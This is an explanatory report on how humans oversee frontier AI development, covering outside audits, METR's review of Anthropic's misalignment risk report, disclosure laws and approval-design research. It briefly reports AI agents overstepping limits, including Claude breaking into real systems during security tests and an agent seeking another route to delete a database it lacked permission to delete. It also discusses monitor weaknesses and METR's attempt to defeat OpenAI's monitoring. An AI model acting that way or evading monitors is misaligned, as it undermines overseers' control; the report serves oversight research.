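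| The information each person had | Whether the approver received the test results or only a summary | A person can open a file without reading it |
| Agents' permissions | What AI agents may do without approval | Someone can change the settings the next day |
| Monitoring results | How often agents misbehave, and how much planted misbehaviour the monitors catch | A low count may mean that the monitors miss a lot |
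| Interviews with staff who can speak freely | Whether people follow the written procedure | Those who volunteer may be unusually unhappy or unusually loyal |

The evidence is most useful when outsiders compare several sources. The decision record might show that the chief executive gave approval at 6:20 p.m., and the email log that the safety team sent her its 90-page report at 6:00. An engineer might then mention that agents had been using the model since Monday. Every document could be accurate, but together with the engineer's account they would show that she had no time to read the report before giving approval, and that agents were already using the model by then.

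*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should examine a company as a whole: its models and software, its computing hardware, and its governance (how people make decisions and who is responsible for them). An auditor who knows who wrote a safety document, and what that person stood to gain, can better judge how far to trust it. Records of how much computing power a company used can also reveal a training run that nobody mentioned.

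### Models that never reach the public

Many outside checks happen shortly before a company releases a model. OpenAI says it has let outside laboratories test early versions of its models since GPT-4. These tests can reveal a dangerous ability in time to delay a launch. But if a company starts using a model internally in January, invites testers in May and releases it in June, its own AI agents will have had four months to cause harm before any outsider tests the model.

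Some models are never released. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, called Model 2, that it had no plans to release. Anthropic considered it slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, its strongest model with outside users. A law or audit that applied only to released models would not have covered Model 2.

Protections can also differ between a company's public products and its other work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. Someone who tested only the public product would have found the filters working. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed the gap itself, but outsiders had depended on the company to notice and report it.

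METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot exercise in which METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would start operating without permission. The companies took part voluntarily, and the exercise covered only one month.

### METR's October review

METR staff reviewed the part of Anthropic's August Risk Report about whether misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic had rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in February.

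Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight". They relied solely on the internal version of the report, which contained material that Anthropic had withheld from the public. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Anthropic had also answered written questions and let METR interview staff. Anthropic could redact any passage of that review or veto its publication. It did neither, and METR made only small changes in response to its comments.

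METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but for a narrower reason than Anthropic gave. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. METR agreed with the conclusion mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It did not think that Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training (training meant to give a model the intended goals) justified the conclusion, and it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was also not confident that the methods used would have detected a higher risk.

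An example with invented figures shows why the reason matters. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model is able to cause a catastrophe, a 10% chance it would try if it could, and a 50% chance nobody would stop it. The overall risk is 0.1%. If a later model has a 60% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe and nothing else changes, the risk is 3%. An argument based on limited ability weakens as models improve, and Anthropic is trying to improve its models as fast as it safely can.

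Anthropic's leaders may have been right to keep using these models, but on METR's reading the decision was safe mostly because the models could not do enough damage. Its safety is much weaker evidence that people at Anthropic would have caught a more capable model misbehaving.

Readers of the public report couldn't have worked this out. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic withheld examples that made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. It may have had a good reason, since a list of what its monitors miss could help somebody evade them. But the omission left the public with too favourable a picture, and people learned of it only because an outsider had read the fuller version. In METR's November assessment of research acceleration, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

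Preparing for an outside review can uncover problems even before the reviewers start. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests, and found three. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

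### Evaluators inside the company

In his September essay on slowing AI development, Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He committed Anthropic to doing this whether or not its rivals did.

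Anthropic began on October 15. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, office space and the use of internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to Boero's French news report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). This improves on the terms of the October review. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names two other evaluators, SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, and mentions early talks with several more.

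OpenAI's position is less definite. Sam Altman expressed support for Amodei's essay, but that did not commit OpenAI to a number of evaluators or a starting date. METR has worked on particular projects there. It investigated the July breach of Hugging Face, and in October it published the results of its attempt to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that METR found several new vulnerabilities. Such an attack tests whether the monitoring works, which evaluators can't learn just from the company's description.

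Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, have also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. As Anthropic describes it, the pledge lets the company choose the auditor or evaluator.

Before the METR team moved in, the newsletter writer Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that the arrangement could not work, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Financial auditors with comparable ties might have to withdraw.

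The objection about authority is the strongest. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. Even legal authority and a large team do not guarantee success. About 65 federal examiners worked on site at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when the bank lost about $6 billion on trades in its London office. METR has six people at Anthropic, which had about 30,000 agents active at once on a single platform. They can examine how Anthropic supervises its agents, but not much of what the agents do.

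### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Anthropic chooses its evaluators and negotiates what they may see. It says they should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR relies mainly on donations and has declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted computing credits and free access to models. Accenture has a more obvious conflict of interest, because a damaging report on Claude could hurt its own sales. In December 2025, it formed a business group with Anthropic to sell Claude-based services and planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude.

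Accounting firms have long faced this problem, because the companies they audit pay them. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and approved accounts that concealed enormous debts. In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricted the other work that auditors could do for the public companies they audit, and created a board to inspect those auditors.

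Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want a waiting period for people who move between an AI company and a firm that audits it, and they want auditors to disclose their financial relationships. They propose standard contracts to stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, including METR, and might benefit from the demand such rules would create, though the rules would also restrict those organisations.

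### Four levels of assurance

Two companies can both announce that they passed an audit even if one had an outsider test a model for three weeks and the other gave a team access to its records for a year. Brundage and colleagues therefore define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | Length | What auditors can see or do | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
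|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Test several versions of a model, read some internal documents, interview key staff | Already |
| 2, moderate | At least months | Repeat some of the company's tests, read decision records, interview staff across departments | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | Inspect every model fully, examine any decision, follow major ones as they happen | Perhaps early 2027 |
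| 4, very high | Continuous | Inspect sites at short notice, use tamper-evident records, check the hardware itself | Perhaps late 2027 |

At level 1, auditors mostly have to believe what the company tells them. They can notice a dangerous ability that standard tests reveal, but not a model the company keeps secret. At level 2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, so they can catch carelessness and cherry-picked results. They might still miss deliberate deception, which the two higher levels are meant to catch. The estimates for those levels assumed that companies and funders would soon start investing heavily in the necessary methods.

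The levels also differ in what they could establish about human control. At level 2, for example, auditors might confirm that "the release gate was followed for this deployment". That would show that someone gave approval, but they could have done so without scrutinizing the deployment. Level 2 interviews could help, because auditors would ask staff how they make decisions in practice and compare the answers with the written policy. Only level 3 auditors could follow a decision to train a model, or to make an exception to a safety rule, while people were still making it.

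Jurkovic and colleagues' October review is hard to place in this scheme because they saw more of the company's internal reasoning than an outsider testing a model would, but tested nothing for the review. The arrangement for METR's embedded staff resembles level 2. It would come closer to level 3 if the staff stayed for years and could examine any decision they chose.

Audits also go out of date, so Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to expire when its assumptions no longer hold. Anthropic's August report described its models as of July 15, and METR published its two reviews 97 and 113 days later. Someone reading the reviews in November could therefore learn only whether the risk had been low in July.

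Some evaluators think it is too early to talk about verification. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues that companies' safety claims are too vague to prove or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy methods that work, independent scientists could reach their own conclusions, and everyone could see which evaluators were lenient. METR could not meet this demanding standard in November because of Anthropic's redactions. It still seems the right standard for human control, because if evaluators say only that they are satisfied, the public has to trust them as well as the company.

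### What the law makes developers disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois passed its own act in 2026. In the EU, companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with a very large amount of computing power. Each must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company reviews risks and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively internally, and how it handles the risk that a model will evade human oversight. If the company makes an important change to the framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons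 for the change within 30 days.

The act also requires developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. The public doesn't see these summaries. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Critical safety incidents include a loss of control that injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's July breach caused no known injuries, so whether a similar case had to be reported would probably depend on whether the model had deceived anyone.

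New York's act is largely modelled on California's but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and it creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. The EU code requires a company to send regulators a report on a model's risks before selling the model in the EU, and in most cases to involve independent evaluators. But *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) points out that the AI Act may not cover internal use outside the EU, and most frontier developers are American.

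The Californian, New York and EU rules require a company to have a process and disclose it, at least to regulators. None of them requires a person to decide whether to train, use or release a model. Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems in use, but not of a developer's own decisions. The EU code comes closest, because signatories must assign responsibility for serious risks at management level and give the people responsible enough staff and information. Under SB 53, a company could apparently let an AI system approve a model's internal use, provided the company published that rule, followed it and described the risks honestly.

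Disclosure can still strengthen human control. If a company publishes a rule that its chief executive approves every major internal use, ignoring that rule breaks California law, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The fine is small for a company with billions in revenue, but the investigation would produce the records that outsiders otherwise can't get.

A broader proposal in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would create a federal oversight system under a civilian agency. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, objected to leaving AI governance inside the national security apparatus and wants it somewhere "it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026). In August the White House went over its own model evaluation framework with several AI companies but did not publish it. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that the act would make independent verification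 a separate profession and help insurers price AI risks.

### Employees who speak up

Employees can report what a company leaves out of its records. An auditor might not think to ask whether the chief executive approved a model only after agents had started using it, but an engineer who was there would know.

Companies have ways to discourage such reports. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to cancel departing employees' vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said OpenAI had never done so, but former employees with shares to lose could hardly have relied on its restraint. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists revealed them.

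Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct. Toner and colleagues observe that these laws miss much of what could go wrong at an AI company, because few laws regulate the most worrying activities. SB 53 partly fills the gap. It forbids developers to punish certain employees for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and pass reports to their directors every quarter.

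The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher qualifies, but the law may not protect a contractor or a product engineer who notices that agents have more access than the company admits. New York's RAISE Act has no comparable section, although the state's general labour law protects workers who report a substantial danger to public health or safety. Since August 2026, the EU has explicitly protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

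### What experts want companies to disclose

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on AI systems that do AI research. Participants came from frontier companies, government, universities and civil society. The workshop report's lead author was Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member.

The participants wanted to know how companies divide their research spending, whom they hire and lay off, and how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones. They thought it especially valuable to know the size and difficulty of the tasks that companies delegate to AI, and how often people review or intervene in that work. They also suggested comparing the computing power used for experiments designed mainly by people with that used for experiments designed mainly by AI. If AI's share rises, it could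 mean that leaders trust its judgement about what to investigate, which is harder to learn from counts of code.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since published some figures of this kind, such as the share of work that Claude leads. The companies chose which figures to release, and SB 53 and the EU code do little to require any. Toner and colleagues warn that companies may select information that supports a story they want investors to believe.

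The experts disagreed about whether disclosure should be mandatory and what the public should see. Some participants with government experience said that companies were willing to share information informally. They worried that a legal duty to disclose would put lawyers in charge of every answer and leave officials stuck with outdated questions. But informal sharing depends on good relations with whoever is in government, and a company can stop sharing when the news is bad.

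One compromise would give the government sensitive details and the public a general summary, but the summary could mislead. For example, the public version of Anthropic's August report sounded more certain about the pace of research than the private version. Officials who receive both versions can check whether the summary is fair, but someone has to assign them that job.

Better data may not settle the argument about where AI research is heading. Some participants expected automation to speed up progress dramatically, while others expected it to stall on tasks that AI can't do. Each group could explain away the other's evidence. If AI handles a task badly, one group might see a lasting obstacle, while the other might say that AI just needs better software tools. Figures on human review are more useful because a company that stops checking its AI agents' work has lost some control, whichever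 group is right.

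## Which designs make human approval effective?

People follow fewer wrong AI recommendations when they judge a case before seeing the AI's answer, and they check automation more when they expect to answer for their accuracy. Planting known errors helps keep them alert. Adding an explanation or a second approver doesn't always help and can even make review worse. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments, and hardly any of it concerns the engineers who approve AI-written code at frontier developers. Researchers have proposed giving those engineers an oral examination that could halt a release, but no frontier developer has tried it.

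| Design | What it is meant to improve | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Judge first, then see the AI's answer | Independence from the AI's suggestion | Less reliance on wrong advice, but also on right advice |
| Make reviewers answer for accuracy | Effort | Fewer errors in flight simulations |
| Plant known errors | Attention | Good laboratory evidence, and routine use in airports |
| Require two approvals | Chances to notice an error | Pairs can do worse than one person |
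| Ask for approval less often | Time for each decision | Little direct testing |

### Judging the case first

The simplest remedy for anchoring is to show the AI's recommendation later. A loan officer, for example, reads the application and records a provisional answer before seeing the recommendation. *Human in the loop needs attention in the loop*, an article by someone who helped redesign such a process, calls this the cheapest change on the list. A company can try it with just a checklist or a collapsed panel.

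In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested ways of presenting an AI's suggestions on 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before they saw the suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. These designs led people to follow wrong advice less often than simply showing the suggestion with an explanation did. Participants rated the most effective designs lowest, so a company that lets its staff choose the software may not get those designs.

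Having people decide before they see an AI's advice can also make them reject good advice. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded their own findings first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion.

This side effect matters when the AI is already accurate. In the example of 1,000 cases, the reviewer catches half of the AI's 20 errors and overturns 1% of its 980 correct outputs, which leaves 19.8 errors. If judging first raised her catch rate to 70% but made her overturn 1.5% of the correct outputs, she would miss six errors and add 14.7, for a total of 20.7. The change would be worthwhile only if the extra errors she catches do more harm than the extra ones she adds, as they often do in crucial decisions.

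In two experiments by Vered and colleagues (2023), which *Human in the loop needs attention in the loop* summarises, showing people the AI's reasons did not reduce automation bias and sometimes increased it. An explanation is most useful when the reviewer can verify it. A link to page 14 of the contract, for example, lets the purchasing manager read the renewal clause herself instead of trusting the AI's claim that the terms are standard.

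### Answering for accuracy

In 1996 Kathleen Mosier and colleagues published two experiments with simulated flights, one on students and one on commercial pilots. In both, people who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But the researchers compared people who reported this feeling with people who did not, and conscientious people may both feel accountable and check more.

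A later experiment on students, by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), provides stronger evidence because the researchers decided who would be accountable and for what. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. A company therefore has to choose carefully what it holds reviewers accountable for, because a bonus like the purchasing manager's makes them accountable for speed instead of accuracy.

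### Planted errors

Airports test their baggage screeners during ordinary work. Software inserts the image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, and the screener has to report it. The software then displays a message that the threat was fictional and records whether she caught it.

This method addresses the difficulty of watching for something rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had volunteers search for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. In a follow-up study, short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people stay alert when targets became rare again.

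To measure how many errors a reviewer misses, a company could plant 20 known errors among her cases each month and remove them before they took effect. Refusal rates don't measure this. If she caught 15 of the 20, her measured catch rate would be 75%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be from 51% to 91%. Several months of results would narrow the range. The planted errors should resemble mistakes the AI has made, because a reviewer who easily spots obvious planted errors may still miss subtle ones.

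Anthropic once slipped a dangerous command into the work of 1,053 testers. Chan and colleagues suggest a similar test for AI research, in which a company directs an AI system to sabotage an experiment and checks whether its normal oversight detects the sabotage. Bodkin and colleagues object that this mainly tests automated monitors and reveals little about whether staff understand the experiment.

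### Adding approvers, or choosing better ones

Two reviewers who each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84% if they worked independently. But each may rely on the other, as the lawyers in *Lacey v. State Farm* may have done. If both reviewers' catch rates fell below about 37% as a result, the pair would catch fewer errors than one careful person does.

*Human in the loop needs attention in the loop* cites a 2018 monitoring study by Cymek in which pairs who received no individual feedback detected fewer failures than people working alone. Requiring two approvals is therefore more promising when neither person can see the other's answer and each gets a separate score. But if either person can block a case, the company will also refuse nearly twice as many good cases as it would with a single approver.

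Choosing the right approver may help more than adding one. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied American judges who could overrule an algorithm's risk score in bail decisions. In the 2023 version of their paper, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, while the other 10% did better. A company could give override power to people who have used it well, but it can identify them only where it later learns which decisions were right. Courts find out whether released defendants return, but employers rarely find out how rejected applicants would have performed.

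### Fewer gates, at steps nobody can undo

*Human in the loop needs attention in the loop* cites research that found people's attention declined measurably within about 15 minutes of steady monitoring, and within five when the work was demanding. A company can respond by asking for approval only before actions it could not reverse.

Anthropic estimates that irreversible actions make up about 0.8% of agents' actions through its developer interface. A supervisor with an hour to review an agent's 1,000 actions has 3.6 seconds for each, but if she reviews only the eight irreversible ones, she has seven and a half minutes for each. Claude Code's users are already somewhat selective in this way, since they reject many more plans than individual actions. But there is little experimental evidence that people given fewer requests catch more of the dangerous ones.

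If the agent decides which actions are irreversible, it controls what the supervisor sees. Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, described another problem in an interview summarised by The Next Web. An agent asked to upgrade a database may decide to delete and recreate it, and if it learns that it lacks permission, it looks for another way to delete it. An approval requirement therefore has to cover every way of causing the same damage, not just one command.

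### How a comprehension audit works

A reviewer can use all of these designs and still approve code she doesn't understand. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing for this directly with comprehension audits, in which the people responsible for a piece of AI research must explain it to independent auditors.

The unit of an audit is a "contribution", such as a completed experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains a model. A contribution may include hundreds of code changes and hundreds of runs by AI agents. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it, however much AI did.

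1. Auditors with expert knowledge spend time inside the company learning its systems. They follow its plans, code changes and use of computing power.
2. They choose a contribution because it is important or new, because people seem to have reviewed it little, or at random.
3. They study the code, results and decision records without telling the team. If these already show careful human work, the auditors can stop there and write down why, unless they drew the contribution at random.
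4. They call a meeting at short notice, lasting perhaps 90 minutes. The team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way, what it depends on and how it can fail.
5. The auditors write a report and give a grade. The team can ask for corrections, then appeal to a review board.

Team members may use AI in the meeting to find and display files, but not to analyse them or produce answers. Between them, the members need a deep understanding of the design, the code's behaviour and the decisions made along the way, but good familiarity with the findings and the analysis is enough. At least one member must be able to answer questions about each important aspect. They do not have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does beyond what the industry already knows.

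| Grade | Reason | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Someone can adequately explain every aspect the auditors examine | Optional advice |
| Conditional pass | A gap in a less critical part, or one left by a departed colleague | A manager must close the gap by a deadline |
| Failure | One critical gap, or a pattern of weak understanding in an important part | The team pauses the work, and the company pauses every release that depends on it |

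The pause after a failure also covers internal use and lasts until the auditors verify that somebody now understands the work. An appeal does not lift the pause. A team that fails to hold the meeting in time faces the same restrictions until it holds one. After repeated failures, the responsible unit loses its right to release anything, and the company must roll back affected releases.

Bodkin and colleagues use two fictional examples, which Claude wrote and they edited, to show which teams would pass. In one, the team explains the overall design well but fails on a follow-up question. In the other, a team that took a shortcut to meet a deadline passes because it understands exactly what it put off. The auditors grade a team's understanding, so it can pass with a decision they consider unwise.

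### Why 22 audits

Auditors can examine only a small sample of a company's work. Suppose a fraction *f* of all contributions would fail an audit. A contribution chosen at random then passes with probability *1 − f*, and *n* of them all pass with probability *(1 − f)ⁿ*. The probability *d* of finding at least one failure is

*d = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ*.

Moving the power to one side gives *(1 − f)ⁿ = 1 − d*. Taking logarithms of both sides then gives the number of audits:

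*n = ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − f)*.

For a 90% chance of detection when 10% of contributions would fail, *n* is ln 0.1 divided by ln 0.9, or −2.303 divided by −0.105. That comes to 21.9, so the auditors need 22. Bodkin and colleagues give the numbers for other cases:

| Share that would fail | 50% chance of detection | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 audits | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
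| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The method suits its main purpose of noticing when a company is losing control of its research in general, but it is poor at finding rare gaps. If only 1% of contributions would fail an audit, auditors would need 230 audits for a 90% chance of finding one, which would take more than two years at two audits a week. To find rare gaps, they would have to look where they already suspect problems.

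The formula also assumes that a team that doesn't understand its work always fails the audit. If half of those teams passed anyway, the 10% failure rate would look like 5%, and the auditors would need 45 audits instead of 22. Even 22 genuine passes would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about one in eight.

### Objections to the audits

Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no track record in real use and that their grading rules are immature. They propose a trial of about three months, with at least two outside auditors and 22 audits. It would take roughly 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the developer's. A failure during the trial would not stop any release.

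If a trial found no serious failures, that could mean either that the staff understood their work or that the auditors could not tell when they didn't. To measure how often a bluff succeeds, the company could send in a few people who had only skimmed the work they were presenting, much as airports test screeners with fake threats.

Researchers who expect an audit might cram for it. Bodkin and colleagues reply that short notice makes this difficult, that auditors can ask unexpected follow-up questions, and that understanding counts only if people had it when they approved the work. Researchers may still prepare for the questions auditors usually ask. This would be useful if it made them read the code before approving it.

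The audits could also create new moral crumple zones, with junior researchers taking the blame for work that their managers told them to hand to AI. Under the proposal, the team answers collectively, a failure cannot affect anyone's performance review, and an executive must fix the problem. This is better protection than most approvers have. But if an audit delays a major launch, colleagues will know who couldn't answer the question and may blame them for the delay.

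The auditors may also face pressure, particularly if the developer pays them or can withdraw their access. Bodkin and colleagues consider compulsory audits a strong remedy when someone other than the developer chooses the auditors. A legal duty would also keep a developer from weakening the audits to keep up with a competitor. Without that duty, executives could remove the power to stop a release whenever they wanted.

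### Licences for reactors and medicines

Some industries already require the people in charge to prove what they know. In the United States, only someone with a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may operate a reactor's controls. Candidates take a written examination and an operating test, partly on a simulator. The licence covers a particular plant and lasts six years, during which operators take further tests. To keep the licence active, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts at the controls every quarter.

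In the European Union, a medicines manufacturer must employ a "qualified person", who certifies that each batch meets the legal requirements before it can go on sale. The qualified person normally has a degree in pharmacy or a related science and at least two years of practical experience. National law can provide for suspending a qualified person who neglects their duties.

Several parts of these systems would suit AI companies. The rule on shifts directly addresses Bainbridge's worry that operators lose skills they don't use. Simulators let examiners see how people respond to faults too dangerous to create in a real plant. The qualified person approves a whole batch at the last point before patients can receive it, and could lose professional standing by signing carelessly. A company could give someone a similar role in approving a frontier model.

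The knowledge that the examiners test is harder to transfer. Bodkin and colleagues point out that these licences concern engineered systems whose principles scientists understand well, while much of a frontier model's behaviour emerges from training and nobody can read it from the code. A chemist can also check a batch of medicine against a specification, such as the dose in each tablet, but no comparable measurement shows that a model is safe to release.

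AI models also change faster than reactors. A reactor may run for decades with the same basic design, so a six-year licence makes sense, but a licence to supervise a particular AI model could be out of date within months. AI companies would therefore do better to copy the repeated testing than the licence itself.

### The case for dropping approval of each decision

Some people responsible for AI agents' safety think better approval screens are the wrong goal. Brandwine says people who approve an agent's actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compares them to nurses, who answer every alarm on their first day but grow less disciplined after weeks of false ones.

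Amazon's alternative is "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity, and the log records which employee it acted for. If the agent causes an outage, the person who deployed it is responsible, even if they didn't approve the step that caused it. Software blocks some destructive actions, caps each agent's permissions, and narrows them further for each task. Brandwine also reports much better results when the system gives a blocked agent the reason. The Next Web reports that IBM also wants people to be accountable at every stage and has called the human in the loop "liability laundering".

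Amazon has nevertheless added human review in some places. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, it introduced extra checks by senior engineers for AI-assisted code changes after incidents in which it lost orders and revenue. Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that in that incident an engineer had followed wrong advice that an agent took from an outdated internal page. The example can be used to argue for or against human review, because the engineer did not catch the agent's mistake, yet Amazon responded by adding checks by more experienced engineers.

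Financial regulators are moving in a similar direction. Executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, have suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop (reported in Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). At roundtables, several participants from banks and insurers wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a whole system can do (Bank of England, 2026).

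The FSB still supports human oversight. In June the FSB (2026) proposed 12 sound practices for boards and senior managers, and Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) lists both accountability and human oversight among the topics. The two are compatible, because a bank's head of lending can be responsible for every automated loan decision while a person still approves the largest ones.

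British banks have already met a problem with overall accountability. Under the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a named person answers for what happens in each area of a financial firm, whether people or software caused it. But Loftus, in *Who is accountable when AI gets it wrong?*, asks how that person can meaningfully do this when AI systems work faster than any human team can follow. BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) complains that the regulator's recent findings on good practice do little to clarify what it expects. If a senior manager only has to accept blame, their approval means no more than an empty signature from someone lower in the company.

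Holding a person accountable for an AI system's decisions works best when the decisions are frequent, each can do only limited harm, and somebody measures the results. A head of lending, for example, can compare defaults and complaints each month and correct the system. Accountability works badly for a choice like publishing a model's weights, because the accountable person may not discover a mistake until it is too late to reverse it.

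Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, argues in *The Law of AI for Good* (2023) that lawmakers compare AI with perfection when they should compare it with the people it would replace. She proposes a right to an automated decision, with no human in the loop, to complement the right to a human one. Someone who expects an official to be prejudiced might well prefer a machine with a better record.

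The bail study supports her, since most of those judges made worse decisions when they overruled the algorithm. So does the fact that even a careful reviewer can add more errors than they remove. But her comparison requires evidence from many similar cases. An insurer can test an AI on thousands of old claims, while a developer deciding whether to release an unusually capable model has few precedents.

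### When AI checks AI

If people are poor at repetitive checking, AI can do more of it. The automated reviewer that Anthropic tested on old code changes would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, but that figure doesn't account for false alarms. Engineers would soon stop paying attention to a reviewer that caught a third of the bugs but objected to half of the harmless changes.

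A second AI reviewer helps less if it resembles the first. Suppose each misses 10% of serious bugs. If their mistakes were independent, only 1% would get past both. But if half of each reviewer's misses came from a shared blind spot, about 5% would. Andrew Devin's *Response to the Financial Stability Board consultation* raises this risk and recommends that companies test AI-assisted oversight and keep enough evidence for others to reconstruct it.

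People can also become less careful when they think a machine has already checked the work. In a 2023 experiment, Cymek and colleagues had people inspect images of circuit boards for defects. Towards the end of the task, those who thought a robot had already checked the boards found about 3.3 of 5 defects, compared with 4.2 for those who worked alone. A company that adds an AI reviewer should therefore measure what its people and the AI catch together.

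People in such a system spend less of their time reading routine output, but they still have to decide what counts as a serious error, plant known errors to test the AI reviewer, read a random sample of the work it passed, and investigate when two reviewers disagree. Anthropic sees its researchers' remaining advantage in choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. A person should also approve the few steps that nobody can undo, and should have enough time to refuse.

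A small team could do this, but its members would need to know more than the reviewers they replaced, and they would get less practice. To give them more, a company could adopt a rule like the one for reactor operators and have the engineers who oversee an AI reviewer spend a set number of days each quarter reviewing code without it. The company could then compare what they found with what the AI had caught.
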